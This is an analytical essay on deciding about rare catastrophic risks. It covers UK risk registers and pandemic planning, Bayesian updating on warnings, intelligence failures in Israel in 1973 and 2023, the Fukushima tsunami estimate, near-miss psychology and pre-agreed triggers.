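Few organisations do this calculation for every hazard, and many start by dropping the least likely ones. The British government did so in its National Risk Assessment, a classified list of possible emergencies. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published the list's entry rules, which admitted a natural hazard or accident only if it had at least a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. The government had already made this cut-off public in 2015, in chapter 1 of its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*.

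A 1 in 20,000 chance over five years is about 1 in 100,000 a year, so the disaster in the example would only just have made the list. For a £20 billion loss, this cut-off is more than 60 times lower than the action threshold, so officials who applied it to accurate estimates would not discard any hazard that justified spending £10 million a year. But the cut-off stays the same however large the loss. If the loss were above £1.25 trillion, the same £10 million a year could be worth spending on a hazard too unlikely to make the list.

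The more serious problem is that officials apply the cut-off to the experts' estimate without first allowing for the chance that the experts' argument is flawed. They would drop a hazard that experts put at 1 in 110,000 a year, even if a modest allowance would raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000.

Whether a hazard passes the cut-off also depends on how narrowly someone describes it. If 100 chemical plants each have a 1 in 30,000 chance of a major explosion within five years, every plant falls below the cut-off, yet the chance of an explosion at one or more of them is about 1 in 300. The British entry rules discouraged very specific scenarios, such as an attack with a particular explosive at a particular site. The stated reason was that such scenarios would be of little use for general planning, but the advice also guards against splitting a risk into parts that each fall below the cut-off.

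Officials put risks that fell just short of the cut-off on a separate list, "Risks under Review". Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, records in its *Module 1 report* that the cut-off changed in 2019 to 1 in 100,000 over one to two years. Under guidance for the new assessment, which the inquiry also published (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024), a steering group had to consider whether a proposed scenario had consequences that no other listed risk would have. This is sensible, because an unlikely event adds little to the planning if a more likely one already requires the same plan.

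Engineers also use fixed probabilities in design standards, which might require every river wall to hold back the flood expected once in 100 years. The builder then doesn't have to estimate what a flood would cost, but a single standard can't suit every place. Suppose that raising a wall to hold back the 1,000-year flood costs another £1 million a year. The higher wall also stops floods between those two sizes, which have a 0.9% chance of happening each year, so it is worth building if such a flood would cost more than about £111 million. A flood is likely to cost that much in a city but not on farmland.

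Another common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Britain's public risk register for 2020 placed 38 risks on a grid with five levels of each. Some organisations multiply the two levels to get a score, which can give rare disasters too little weight. If each level is ten times higher than the one below, a hazard at level 3 for both likelihood and impact has the same expected loss as one at level 1 for likelihood and level 5 for impact, but their scores are 9 and 5. The top impact level also usually has no upper limit, so losses of £20 billion and £2 trillion may get the same score.

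*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by a House of Lords committee, found that the British matrix could mislead officials and give them false confidence. The likelihood of many hazards was uncertain by a factor of ten or more. Officials set the impact level by averaging scores for different kinds of harm, an average that John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, considered meaningless. The assessment also looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who ran the unit that produced it, defended this because longer forecasts are more uncertain, but Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser at the time, told the committee that a two-year outlook gives "the wrong answer". The committee concluded that the system was biased against unlikely events with severe consequences. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton had told the committee that Britain was probably poorly prepared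 for such events and for any risk whose likelihood was hard to estimate.

### British planning for a pandemic

Hallett concluded that Britain was badly prepared for a pandemic, although in 2019 many people there and abroad thought it was one of the best prepared countries in the world. An international index of health security ranked it second. A low probability estimate did not cause the poor preparation. A briefing for Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, described pandemic influenza as the government's highest risk and put its likelihood at 3% a year, based on three pandemics in the 20th century. At that likelihood, a measure that costs £10 million a year pays for itself if it avoids £333 million of losses when a pandemic comes.

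The planners' main mistake was to prepare for mass deaths from influenza but not from other new diseases. For each type of risk, they described a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a severe but plausible version of the event, and infectious diseases had two. In one, an influenza pandemic would infect half the population and kill 750,000 people, or 820,000 in the 2019 version. In the other, a new disease other than influenza would kill about 200. The 2017 public version gave "up to 100 fatalities" for new diseases, which included coronaviruses. In a House of Lords debate (2023), the committee's chair contrasted that figure with some 211,000 deaths from Covid-19.

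The low figure of around 200 deaths came from the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003, which was also caused by a coronavirus. In 2013 an expert committee on dangerous pathogens had advised that another outbreak like SARS was likely, but that it could suggest "no estimate of likelihood or impact" beyond that. Although the experts had admitted that they didn't know how bad a new disease might be, the health department based its scenario only on SARS. Other departments had no reason to think that a coronavirus might need a national plan.

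Planners also paid too little attention to stopping a disease from spreading. In the influenza scenario, they took mass infection for granted and concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. In the scenario for other diseases, they assumed that contact tracing would control the outbreak. Nobody planned for a disease that would spread as widely as pandemic influenza but that testing, tracing and isolation might slow. In terms of the action threshold, planners had set *L* far too low for new diseases. They had also set *e* close to zero for measures to contain influenza, and a measure with an *e* of zero is not worth buying at any probability.

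In 2013 Mark Walport, then chief scientific adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment well for handling emergencies but unevenly for preventing them. He raised this twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry he had begun to sound like "a broken record".

Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible from 2016 to 2020, said that it lacked the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. Several departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown what coronaviruses could do. She may have judged the planners with some hindsight, since experts across the Western world had advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and she agrees that it still is. But officials had already imagined a large coronavirus outbreak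 in Britain in 2016, when they ran an exercise on MERS called Alice.

The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the risk assessment in 2021, recommended that officials stop prioritising risks mainly by likelihood and instead look mainly at how severe the impact would be and how well the country could cope. Hallett agreed. This would help with hazards whose likelihood nobody can estimate, but officials who ignored likelihood altogether would have no way to choose between two equally severe disasters if they could prepare for only one. The change would also have done little to fix the pandemic plans, because planners already considered a pandemic likely.

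The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) accepted the "spirit" of the Lords' report, and a new risk assessment that year included more general pandemic scenarios. In its reply to Hallett, the UK Government (2025) accepted that planning should not rest on a single scenario. It kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities, and promised that by 2026 it would pilot an assessment based on preparedness rather than likelihood.

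### Adjusting the burden of proof to the stakes

Officials who use a fixed cut-off or score can easily overlook how large the loss could be. Price sums up the alternative as "big bang, low bar", meaning that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wants the phrase to become as familiar as "correlation is not causation", so that it is easier to challenge people who forget the principle.

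The principle follows from the action threshold. If the loss in the example were £20 trillion rather than £20 billion, and the cost and effectiveness of preparation stayed the same, the threshold would fall from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 1.6 million. If protection also cost a thousand times more, the threshold would stay at 1 in 1,600. A low threshold is therefore easiest to justify for cheap responses, such as a second analysis or a monitoring programme, and harder for shutting down an industry.

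Price's main example is a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about a future AI catastrophe when AI was already causing harm. Price objects that *Nature* had nowhere near the expertise it needed to dismiss a danger that leading researchers took seriously, though he takes no side on how dangerous AI is. The editorial's concern about attention is also about limited resources, because time spent on one risk is not available for another. Price accepts this limit, but thinks that regulators have to deal with both present and future risks and would handle them better together.

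He also suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. This limit is hard to apply because airlines make about 100,000 flights a day and it isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI.

The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Price quotes, makes a related argument about evidence. She says that when a mistake would be serious, we hold people responsible for considering its consequences before they decide, and that scientists should not be excused from this responsibility. Emergency rooms, for example, treat many people for heart attacks they are not having, to avoid sending home the few who are.

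The same reasoning gives the action threshold. In the example, preparing for a disaster that doesn't come wastes £10 million, and failing to prepare for one that does costs £15.99 billion more than preparing would have. The second mistake is 1,599 times as costly, so the country should prepare unless the odds against the disaster are longer than 1,599 to 1. Similarly, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is at least 91% sure.

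Following Douglas's view risks counting the stakes twice. If an expert raises an estimate because the disaster would be terrible, and a minister then multiplies it by the size of the loss, the country will overspend. It seems better for experts to give their honest probability, along with their doubts about the argument behind it, and for the minister to apply the threshold. But experts often give a verdict instead of a number. An expert who announces that there is "no danger" has already decided how much risk is acceptable, so it is reasonable for Douglas to demand that they consider the consequences of being wrong.

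### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Price concedes that a big enough imagined disaster could justify forbidding almost anything. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens an unimaginable harm if he doesn't get it. The victim thinks the threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always threaten a greater harm.

The action threshold can require a country to prepare for a very unlikely catastrophe if the claimed loss is large enough. For a claimed loss of a billion billion pounds, the threshold for spending £10 million would be about 1 in 80 billion. No safety argument is reliable enough to show that a probability is below that, so the country would have to spend the £10 million.

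Price's reliance on expertise helps distinguish an engineer who can describe how a seal might fail from a stranger with a story. It is less useful when qualified people disagree about a speculative mechanism. He adds that the claimed probabilities for AI are "very far from tiny", which may be right, but doesn't help with a disaster that is very improbable.

If a claim becomes ten times less plausible whenever the claimed loss becomes ten times larger, the expected loss stays the same, and a stranger making a threat gains nothing by exaggerating it. This assumption seems right for threats that people invent, but it can fail for real hazards. In the record of nuclear accidents, a loss ten times larger was only about five times rarer, so each tenfold increase in the loss roughly doubled the expected loss.

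Precautions can cause large losses too. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, authorities closed about 300 airports in 12 countries because ash might damage aircraft engines. The closures affected 7 million passengers and cost airlines $1.7 billion. The Lords committee cited the eruption as an example of how poor preparation and strict precaution can lead to an excessive response. British officials had never assessed the risk from Icelandic volcanoes, and planning in advance might have allowed a more limited response. An assessment of the improbable disasters a technology might cause should also include those it might prevent.

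Some decision theorists would avoid the problem by extending the screening cut-off to all decisions and treating every probability below a fixed limit as zero. This blocks the mugger's argument and avoids relying on very small numbers, which are often little more than guesses. But a limit of 1 in a million would also give people no reason to wear a seat belt to avoid being killed, because in the figures Slovic and colleagues used, the chance of dying on a single car trip is below that limit. The limit could apply to a lifetime of driving instead, but that would require a rule for deciding which risks to group together and over what period.

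The limit also makes the justified spending change abruptly. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of £20 trillion and preparation would avoid 80% of it, spending up to £16 million a year would be worthwhile at a probability of 1 in a million. If a new calculation lowered that probability by 1%, it would fall below the limit, and the justified spending would drop to zero. People would be tempted to argue over tiny changes in an estimate that is probably uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

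A limit is easier to defend as a way to save time than as a claim that small risks don't matter. An organisation can reasonably skip detailed planning for a hazard below its limit, provided it has allowed for the chance that the argument behind the estimate is flawed, grouped similar hazards together and kept the hazard on a list for review.

### The dispute between Taleb and Tetlock

Even an accurate probability may not be enough, because the threshold also depends on the size of the loss. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks forecasting tournaments miss the size of the loss, which he considers the more important half of the problem. Forecasters typically estimate the probability of an event above a given size, such as a pandemic that kills at least a million people. But one such pandemic might kill a million and another a hundred million.

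Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, set out the difference mathematically. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that the loss exceeds *x*. The expected loss from all events larger than *K* is

*G* = *K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* to infinity.

The first term is what the expected loss would be if every such event only just reached *K*. The integral adds the losses beyond *K*, and it can be much larger than the first term. If losses follow a power law with exponent *a*, so that *P*(*x*) is proportional to 1/*x*^*a*, the total is *K* × *P*(*K*) × *a*/(*a* − 1) whenever *a* is above 1. The expected loss is then 1.5 times the first term for an exponent of 3, and 11 times for an exponent of 1.1.

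At an exponent of 1 or below, the integral is infinite. Taleb and colleagues put the exponents for both pandemics and wars well below 1. A pandemic can't kill more people than exist, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on the maximum possible death toll. If the exponent is 0.7 and a pandemic could kill up to 8 billion people, the average death toll among pandemics that kill at least a million would be about 47 million. With a maximum of 800 million, the average would be about 22 million. A forecaster could know the exact probability of passing a million deaths and still not know which average was right.

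Taleb and colleagues also show that a small error in an event's probability can correspond to a huge error in its size. With an exponent of 0.7, a planner who prepares for the 1-in-100 event instead of the intended 1-in-1,000 event has prepared for one about 27 times too small.

Taleb and colleagues were replying to a 2022 paper by Tetlock, Mellers and a colleague, which called the choice between the two approaches a false dichotomy. According to Taleb's team, Tetlock's team argued that probabilities from tournaments can provide information about extreme losses and help to flag them. Taleb's team answers that being good at predicting *P*(*K*) "provides no information" about *G*, and that the two can move in opposite directions. For instance, if the chance of a disaster falls from 1% to 0.5% while its typical cost rises from £20 billion to £100 billion, the expected loss rises from £200 million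 to £500 million.

"No information" seems too strong, because if the curve keeps its shape, the expected loss is proportional to *P*(*K*), and a probability a hundred times too low makes the expected loss a hundred times too low. NASA's managers knew what a lost shuttle would cost but were badly wrong about the probability. In the running example, the decision changed when the probability rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 990, although the loss stayed at £20 billion.

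Taleb and colleagues are more convincing when they ask whether anyone would act differently if forecasters refined their estimate of the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. By the threshold rule, the refinement would change the decision only if the threshold lay between the two figures. The evidence that tournaments can improve forecasts comes mostly from fairly common events, and the errors that change decisions about rare disasters are often much larger than two percentage points.

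Forecasters could meet part of the objection by giving separate probabilities for a million, 10 million and 100 million deaths, which would show how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. But the largest events are too rare for anyone to score those forecasts, so an analyst would still have to choose a shape for the far end of the curve. Better probabilities therefore help most when the loss is roughly known, or when a contract or a physical limit caps it, and much less with wars and pandemics, where most of the expected loss may come from events larger than any on record.

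### Measures that pay at many probabilities

When neither the probability nor the loss is well known, it makes sense to look for preparations with a very low threshold, because they are worth buying at most plausible values of both. One way to lower the threshold is to spend less. A plan that costs £100,000 a year to keep up to date and would avoid 10% of the £20 billion loss has a threshold of 1 in 20,000, compared with 1 in 1,600 for the full protection. The UK Government is taking this approach with "hibernated" research, in which scientists design studies in advance and start them only when a pandemic arrives.

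Preparation is also easier to justify when one measure works against many hazards. Suppose there are 20 unrelated hazards, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of causing a £20 billion loss. The expected loss from each is £1 million a year, so protection against only one of them is not worth £10 million a year. But the combined probability is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so a measure that avoids 80% of the loss from any of them would save an expected £16 million a year for the same £10 million.

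Very different disasters can cut off electricity, block roads and fill hospitals, so planners can prepare for those consequences without knowing which disaster will come. This is the strongest argument for the general resilience that the Lords committee recommended. The engineer Jim Hall told the committee that about 15% of British homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk. Protecting a substation may help many people whose own homes would never flood, and may also help against storms and sabotage.

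Some measures are useful even if no disaster comes. Germany's federal civil protection agency, for example, has about 80,000 members, 99% of them volunteers, who provide technical help in many kinds of emergency. If a measure brings everyday benefits worth *B* a year, its threshold falls to (*C* − *B*)/(*eL*). If the measure in the example costs £10 million and brings everyday benefits of £9 million, its threshold drops from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 16,000. If the everyday benefits exceed the cost, the measure is worth buying whatever the probability of disaster. Improving public health may be one such measure. Hallett found that widespread heart disease, diabetes and obesity had made Britain more vulnerable to Covid-19, and reducing them would be worthwhile even without another pandemic.

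General measures can't replace all specific ones. Spare hospital beds are useful in almost any emergency, but they don't stop an infection from spreading. That takes measures with narrower uses, such as a laboratory that can test for a new virus. The Lords committee therefore wanted the national assessment to be organised around consequences that many risks share, with a shorter list of risks that are severe or unusual enough to need their own plans.

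## How a confident low estimate weakens the response to warnings

A disaster often follows warnings, such as troops gathering near a border or a new calculation of how high a wave could reach. People judge a warning against what they already believe. If experts have told them that the disaster is almost impossible, even a good warning may barely change their minds. They may be reasoning correctly from an estimate that was too low.

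### How much a warning should change an estimate

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the correct size of the change. It needs two numbers. The prior is the probability someone held before the new evidence arrived. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 1 in 20 becomes odds of 1 to 19:

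odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a sign is 20 times more likely if an attack is coming than if it isn't. An official who had put the chance of an attack at 1 in 1,000 should raise it to about 2% after seeing the sign (odds of 20 to 999). An official who had put it at 1 in 20 should raise it to about 51% (odds of 20 to 19). Both have read the sign correctly, but the first will probably ask for another report, while the second will probably raise the alarm. If 1 in 20 was the right starting estimate, the first official's mistake happened before the sign appeared, and an inquiry that looked only at how the official handled the warning would not find it.

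More warnings can make up for a bad prior, as long as they are independent. The table shows the probability after one, two and three independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Prior | After one | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 51% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 29% | 89% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.8% |

Failing to update is a different fault, in which someone changes an estimate by less than the evidence requires, whatever the prior was. Officials who still call an attack unlikely after several strong, independent warnings are probably doing this, unless their prior was extremely low. It is hard to tell which fault occurred, because officials rarely write down a prior or a likelihood ratio. Several reports may also come from one informant, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single report.

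An analyst can also count a low prior twice. Suppose tanks gather at a border, and the analyst reasons that they must be there for an exercise because the enemy doesn't want war. That belief lowers the likelihood ratio, say from 20 to 2, and the analyst then applies the low prior as well. With a prior of 1 in 20, the estimated probability of war is about 10% instead of 51%.

The best protection against an overconfident prior is to allow for error in the argument behind it. Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, but there is a 5% chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 1 in 20. The overall prior is then about 1 in 400. Three warnings like those in the table raise it to 95%, compared with 0.8% without the allowance. Nearly all of the increase comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so the warnings are evidence against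 the argument as well as evidence of danger. Experts who gave that possibility zero probability would not revise it upward after any number of warnings.

### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Most of Israel's army were reservists, and it had only begun to call them up that morning. Israel held off the invasion, but more than 2,500 of its soldiers died in the war. The Agranat Commission (1974), which the government appointed to investigate, put the main blame on the army's Intelligence Branch and its director, Eliyahu Zeira.

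Intelligence officers had relied on a theory, which became known as "the conception", that Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Egypt still lacked the aircraft, so war seemed unlikely. The theory had once described Egyptian thinking fairly well, but by late 1972 President Anwar Sadat had decided to fight without waiting for the aircraft. The officers' estimate stayed the same even though the theory behind it was now wrong.

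Warnings accumulated in the week before the war. An assessment of 2 October reported information that Syria was expected to attack the Golan Heights, then argued that the Syrians did not believe they could succeed alone, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman Tov gave his superior documents pointing to Egyptian preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. That day's summary still gave war a "low probability", and the generals and ministers who read the Branch's reports did not know what the analysts thought.

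Zeira's defence was partly sound. Egypt had massed troops for exercises in 1971, 1972 and May 1973. According to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*, he told the commission that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time takes it for a drill. Earlier false alarms do make a build-up weaker evidence of war. But Israel had fought a major war about once a decade, in 1948, 1956 and 1967, while Egypt had recently massed troops for exercises about once a year. If troops also mass before every war, those rates imply about ten build-ups for exercises and one for war each decade, so the chance that a given build-up would end in war was about one in eleven, or 9%.

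This crude figure leaves out whatever made October different. The Agranat Commission found that the size and positioning of the forces were unprecedented. Even 9% would probably have justified calling up some reservists for a week. The commission thought the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week and an extensive one by Friday morning, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

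Elazar had some reason to hesitate. In the spring he had put the army on a costly alert although Zeira thought war unlikely, and no war came. This made Zeira look like the better judge, but it was weak evidence that he was, because even if the chance of war that spring had been 20%, the most likely result would still have been peace.

The low estimate probably did the most harm because Zeira had also promised the army that he would always give enough warning for an orderly call-up. The army relied on this promise and had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts by themselves. One mistake about the enemy's intentions could therefore make both the forecast and the defence fail. Zeira's confidence also reduced the amount of evidence gathered, as well as its effect. The commission found that he had failed to use further means of gathering information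 that might have revealed more.

The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions this explanation, which it traces to the commission's five members, and notes that military planners need working assumptions. Planners do need them, but they can also decide in advance what evidence would make them abandon one. The Intelligence Branch had evidently not done this for the conception.

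### Israel in October 2023

Fifty years and a day later, the Palestinian group Hamas, which ruled Gaza, broke through the border, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its first investigations in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, published its findings in March.

The IDF had again relied on a belief about what its enemy wanted. Its investigators found that the military had considered Hamas deterred since an 11-day conflict in May 2021, according to JNS, a news agency. Israeli intelligence also saw Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, as a pragmatist, according to the summary of the investigators' report in FDD's *IDF Failed in its Mission to Protect Civilians* (2025).

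Months of quiet on the border should have changed the estimate very little, even though they seemed to support the belief that Hamas was deterred. Hamas would have kept the border fairly quiet whether it was deterred or preparing a surprise attack, so the likelihood ratio of a quiet month was close to 1.

The clearest warning came in 2022, when Israeli military intelligence obtained Hamas's plan for a mass attack, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall". Officers dismissed it as unrealistic. Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* that the chief of staff did not know the plan existed. In July 2023, a signals intelligence analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary, according to a New York Times investigation later that year.

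The officers could reasonably have said that armed groups draw up many plans they never carry out. Capturing such a plan may be only a few times more likely if an attack is coming than if one isn't. An exercise that matches the plan makes the warning considerably stronger, because a group has less reason to practise an attack it doesn't intend to make. The officers also seem to have dismissed the warning largely because of their view of what Hamas was able and willing to do, and the plan should have led them to question that view.

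More signs appeared the night before the attack, when Hamas fighters activated Israeli SIM cards in their phones. They had done this before without attacking, so officers had an innocent explanation, much as Zeira had in 1973. Dawn (2025) reported that commanders saw no urgent threat and did not reinforce the border.

Both agencies were investigating themselves and had reasons to spread the blame. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Shin Bet criticised government policies of propping up Hamas rule to maintain calm. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office replied that the agency's head had not woken him on the night of the attack. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy, describes a flawed conception as only one of many competing explanations for the failure.

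The IDF's investigators also found that the military had focused on other enemies, especially Hezbollah in Lebanon, and had relied too heavily on intelligence and barriers. If so, doubting that Hamas was deterred would not have been enough, because the troops at the border still depended on a warning. The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that three of the investigation's findings match the Agranat Commission's: underestimating the enemy, missing warning signs and being unprepared for an attack.

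### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The owners of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant received their warning in the form of a calculation. In July 2002, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which also publishes the probabilities of earthquakes on Japan's faults, concluded that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along a long stretch of the Pacific coast. It estimated the chance of one in any particular part of that stretch at about 6% within 30 years. No such earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima.

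In 2008 a subsidiary of TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, used this assessment to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the site. The reactors stood about 10 metres above the sea, and TEPCO had designed its protection for waves of about 6 metres. In July 2008 Sakae Muto, deputy chief of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter before TEPCO acted. The society had not finished its study when a tsunami of up to 15 metres flooded the plant on 11 March 2011. The accident led to 44 deaths, mainly of sick and elderly people forced to leave a local hospital, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*.

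Muto had some reason to doubt the assessment. The headquarters had rated the reliability of this part of it fairly low, and the civil engineers' existing method predicted much lower waves. Japanese courts have disagreed about whether the assessment was reliable enough to require action.

| Court and date | Case | View of the warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo District Court, September 2019 | Criminal negligence | Doubtful that the assessment was objectively reliable | Three executives acquitted |
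| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Residents against the state | Wave calculation reasonable | State not liable |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Shareholders against executives | Assessment had considerable scientific reliability | Four executives ordered to pay 13.3 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Criminal negligence | Tsunami of that size unforeseeable | Remaining acquittals final |
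| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Shareholders against executives | Tsunami of that size unforeseeable | Order to pay overturned |

The shareholders' case depended on whether the executives could leave the plant as it was after receiving the 15.7-metre estimate (Nuclear Engineering International). In 2022 the district court accepted that Muto could ask for a study, but not that TEPCO could do nothing in the meantime. It held that operators had to prevent an accident even if the possibility was remote (The Asahi Shimbun, *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*, 2022). The High Court reversed the ruling in 2025 (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*).

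In the criminal case, the Supreme Court likewise held that the executives could not have foreseen a tsunami of that size, Newsday reported. CNIC, an anti-nuclear campaign group, objects in its *News Watch* that executives delayed and rejected measures that employees had requested and the company's executive committee had already approved.

As Price argued about the shuttle launch, a safety decision should need much less proof than a criminal conviction. If protection costing 50 billion yen would have prevented the accident, and the loss was 13.3 trillion yen, the district court's figure, then the protection would have been worth buying at any chance of such a tsunami above about 0.4% over the plant's remaining life. The headquarters had put the chance at around 6% over 30 years. Even if that assessment had only a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and the risk was otherwise zero, the chance would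 have been 0.6%, still above the threshold.

The margin is smaller than it looks because the plant was already old and nobody in 2008 knew how large the loss would be. The protection might also have failed. The industry association JAIF reports that the Supreme Court called the wave calculation reasonable when it rejected the residents' claims against the state in 2022. But the court found that a sea wall built to that calculation would probably not have stopped the actual tsunami, which was larger and came from a different direction. Waterproof doors and generators on higher ground would have cost less than a wall and depended less on predicting the wave correctly. TEPCO could have installed them while the engineers did their study.

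### Learning the wrong lesson from a near miss

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but by luck did not. People can take it as evidence of danger or of safety. Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested which they do in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*. They asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar for the near miss and the success but significantly different for the failure, although only luck separated the near miss from a failure.

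In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley found that the near miss made the danger feel smaller without necessarily lowering people's estimates of its probability. If so, an organisation could keep an accurate estimate on file while its managers took steadily larger risks.

People can reasonably lower their estimate of a risk somewhat after escaping harm. Suppose a homeowner thinks a certain kind of storm has either a 10% or a 40% chance of wrecking the house, and considers both equally plausible, which makes the average 25%. One escape should lower that average to 22%, and three escapes to 17%. But a homeowner who already knows the exact chance should keep the same estimate after an escape, because luck in one storm does not change the odds in the next.

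Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found the same effect with natural disasters. Participants who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate from a hurricane. According to Newswise, they did so despite information suggesting a high risk, and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters behaved like the public.

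The effect depends on how the near miss looks. In Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), people who heard about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who heard nothing or who heard about one with visible damage. Hearing about a harmless near miss seemed to make people more optimistic in general. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes a disaster that people think they avoided from one that "almost happened". The second description makes people more likely to prepare.

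Most of these results come from hypothetical choices. Dillon describes a real case from 1996, when South Carolina residents evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that this false alarm played only a minor role in whether people evacuated for Hurricane Fran later that year. In *The day after the disaster*, Liang, Rakow and colleagues (2022) pooled seven experiments with 841 people who faced simulated disasters on a computer, and found that near misses prompted a small reaction. There is therefore good evidence that escaping a disaster unharmed can make people careless, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens outside the laboratory.

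### How a warning sign becomes normal

Near misses can also recur until an organisation stops treating them as near misses. Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the shuttle's booster seals. In her account, NASA repeated the same sequence several times. Engineers found unexpected damage, officials formally recognised a higher risk, engineers analysed and explained the damage, and officials accepted the risk and flew again. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight, so slightly worse damage seemed only slightly abnormal.

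Each time people accepted the damage, they treated it as weaker evidence of danger, which in Bayes' rule means a lower likelihood ratio. Once engineers expected erosion on an ordinary flight, more of it hardly suggested danger to them, because they were comparing each flight with recent flights instead of with the original design.

Vaughan also warned against judging these people by what became obvious later. Damage appeared on some flights and not on others, and officials received each report along with many about other parts. Someone who knows which part failed can pick out a clear series of warnings that nobody saw as a series at the time. The same caution applies to the Israeli officers and to TEPCO, although in all three cases some people did see the danger and say so.

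### What voters reward

Even leaders who take a warning seriously may gain little from acting on it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

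Preparedness budgets were much smaller than relief budgets, which makes any reward from voters for preparedness spending harder to detect. But the result is plausible because voters can see relief payments but not the damage that preparation prevented. The incentive to prepare is probably even weaker for rarer disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a president who serves eight years has a 92% chance of leaving office before it happens. An expert's statement that the disaster is very unlikely also gives the president an excuse if it does happen.

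### Agreeing on triggers in advance

One remedy is to decide what to do about a warning before it arrives. Officials agree which sign will trigger which action while nobody is tired, embarrassed or behind schedule. They can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strong the sign must be. If an action is worth taking when the probability of the threat is above 5%, and the prior probability is 1 in 1,000, the sign must be at least 53 times as likely when the threat is real as when it is not.

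Automatic triggers can work well. The reactors operating at Fukushima Daiichi shut down by themselves when the earthquake shook them, so no manager had to decide whether the shaking was serious. In Bangladesh in July 2020, a flood forecast passed a level that the United Nations had agreed on beforehand, and aid agencies sent cash to thousands of households before the water peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues found in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021) that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood. However, floods are common in Bangladesh, so forecasters had plenty of past data for setting the level.

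Triggers are much less useful if the people they constrain can waive them. In July 1985, after serious seal damage on an earlier flight, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches. Managers then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. They would have found this harder if they had needed the consent of someone who wasn't responsible for the launch schedule.

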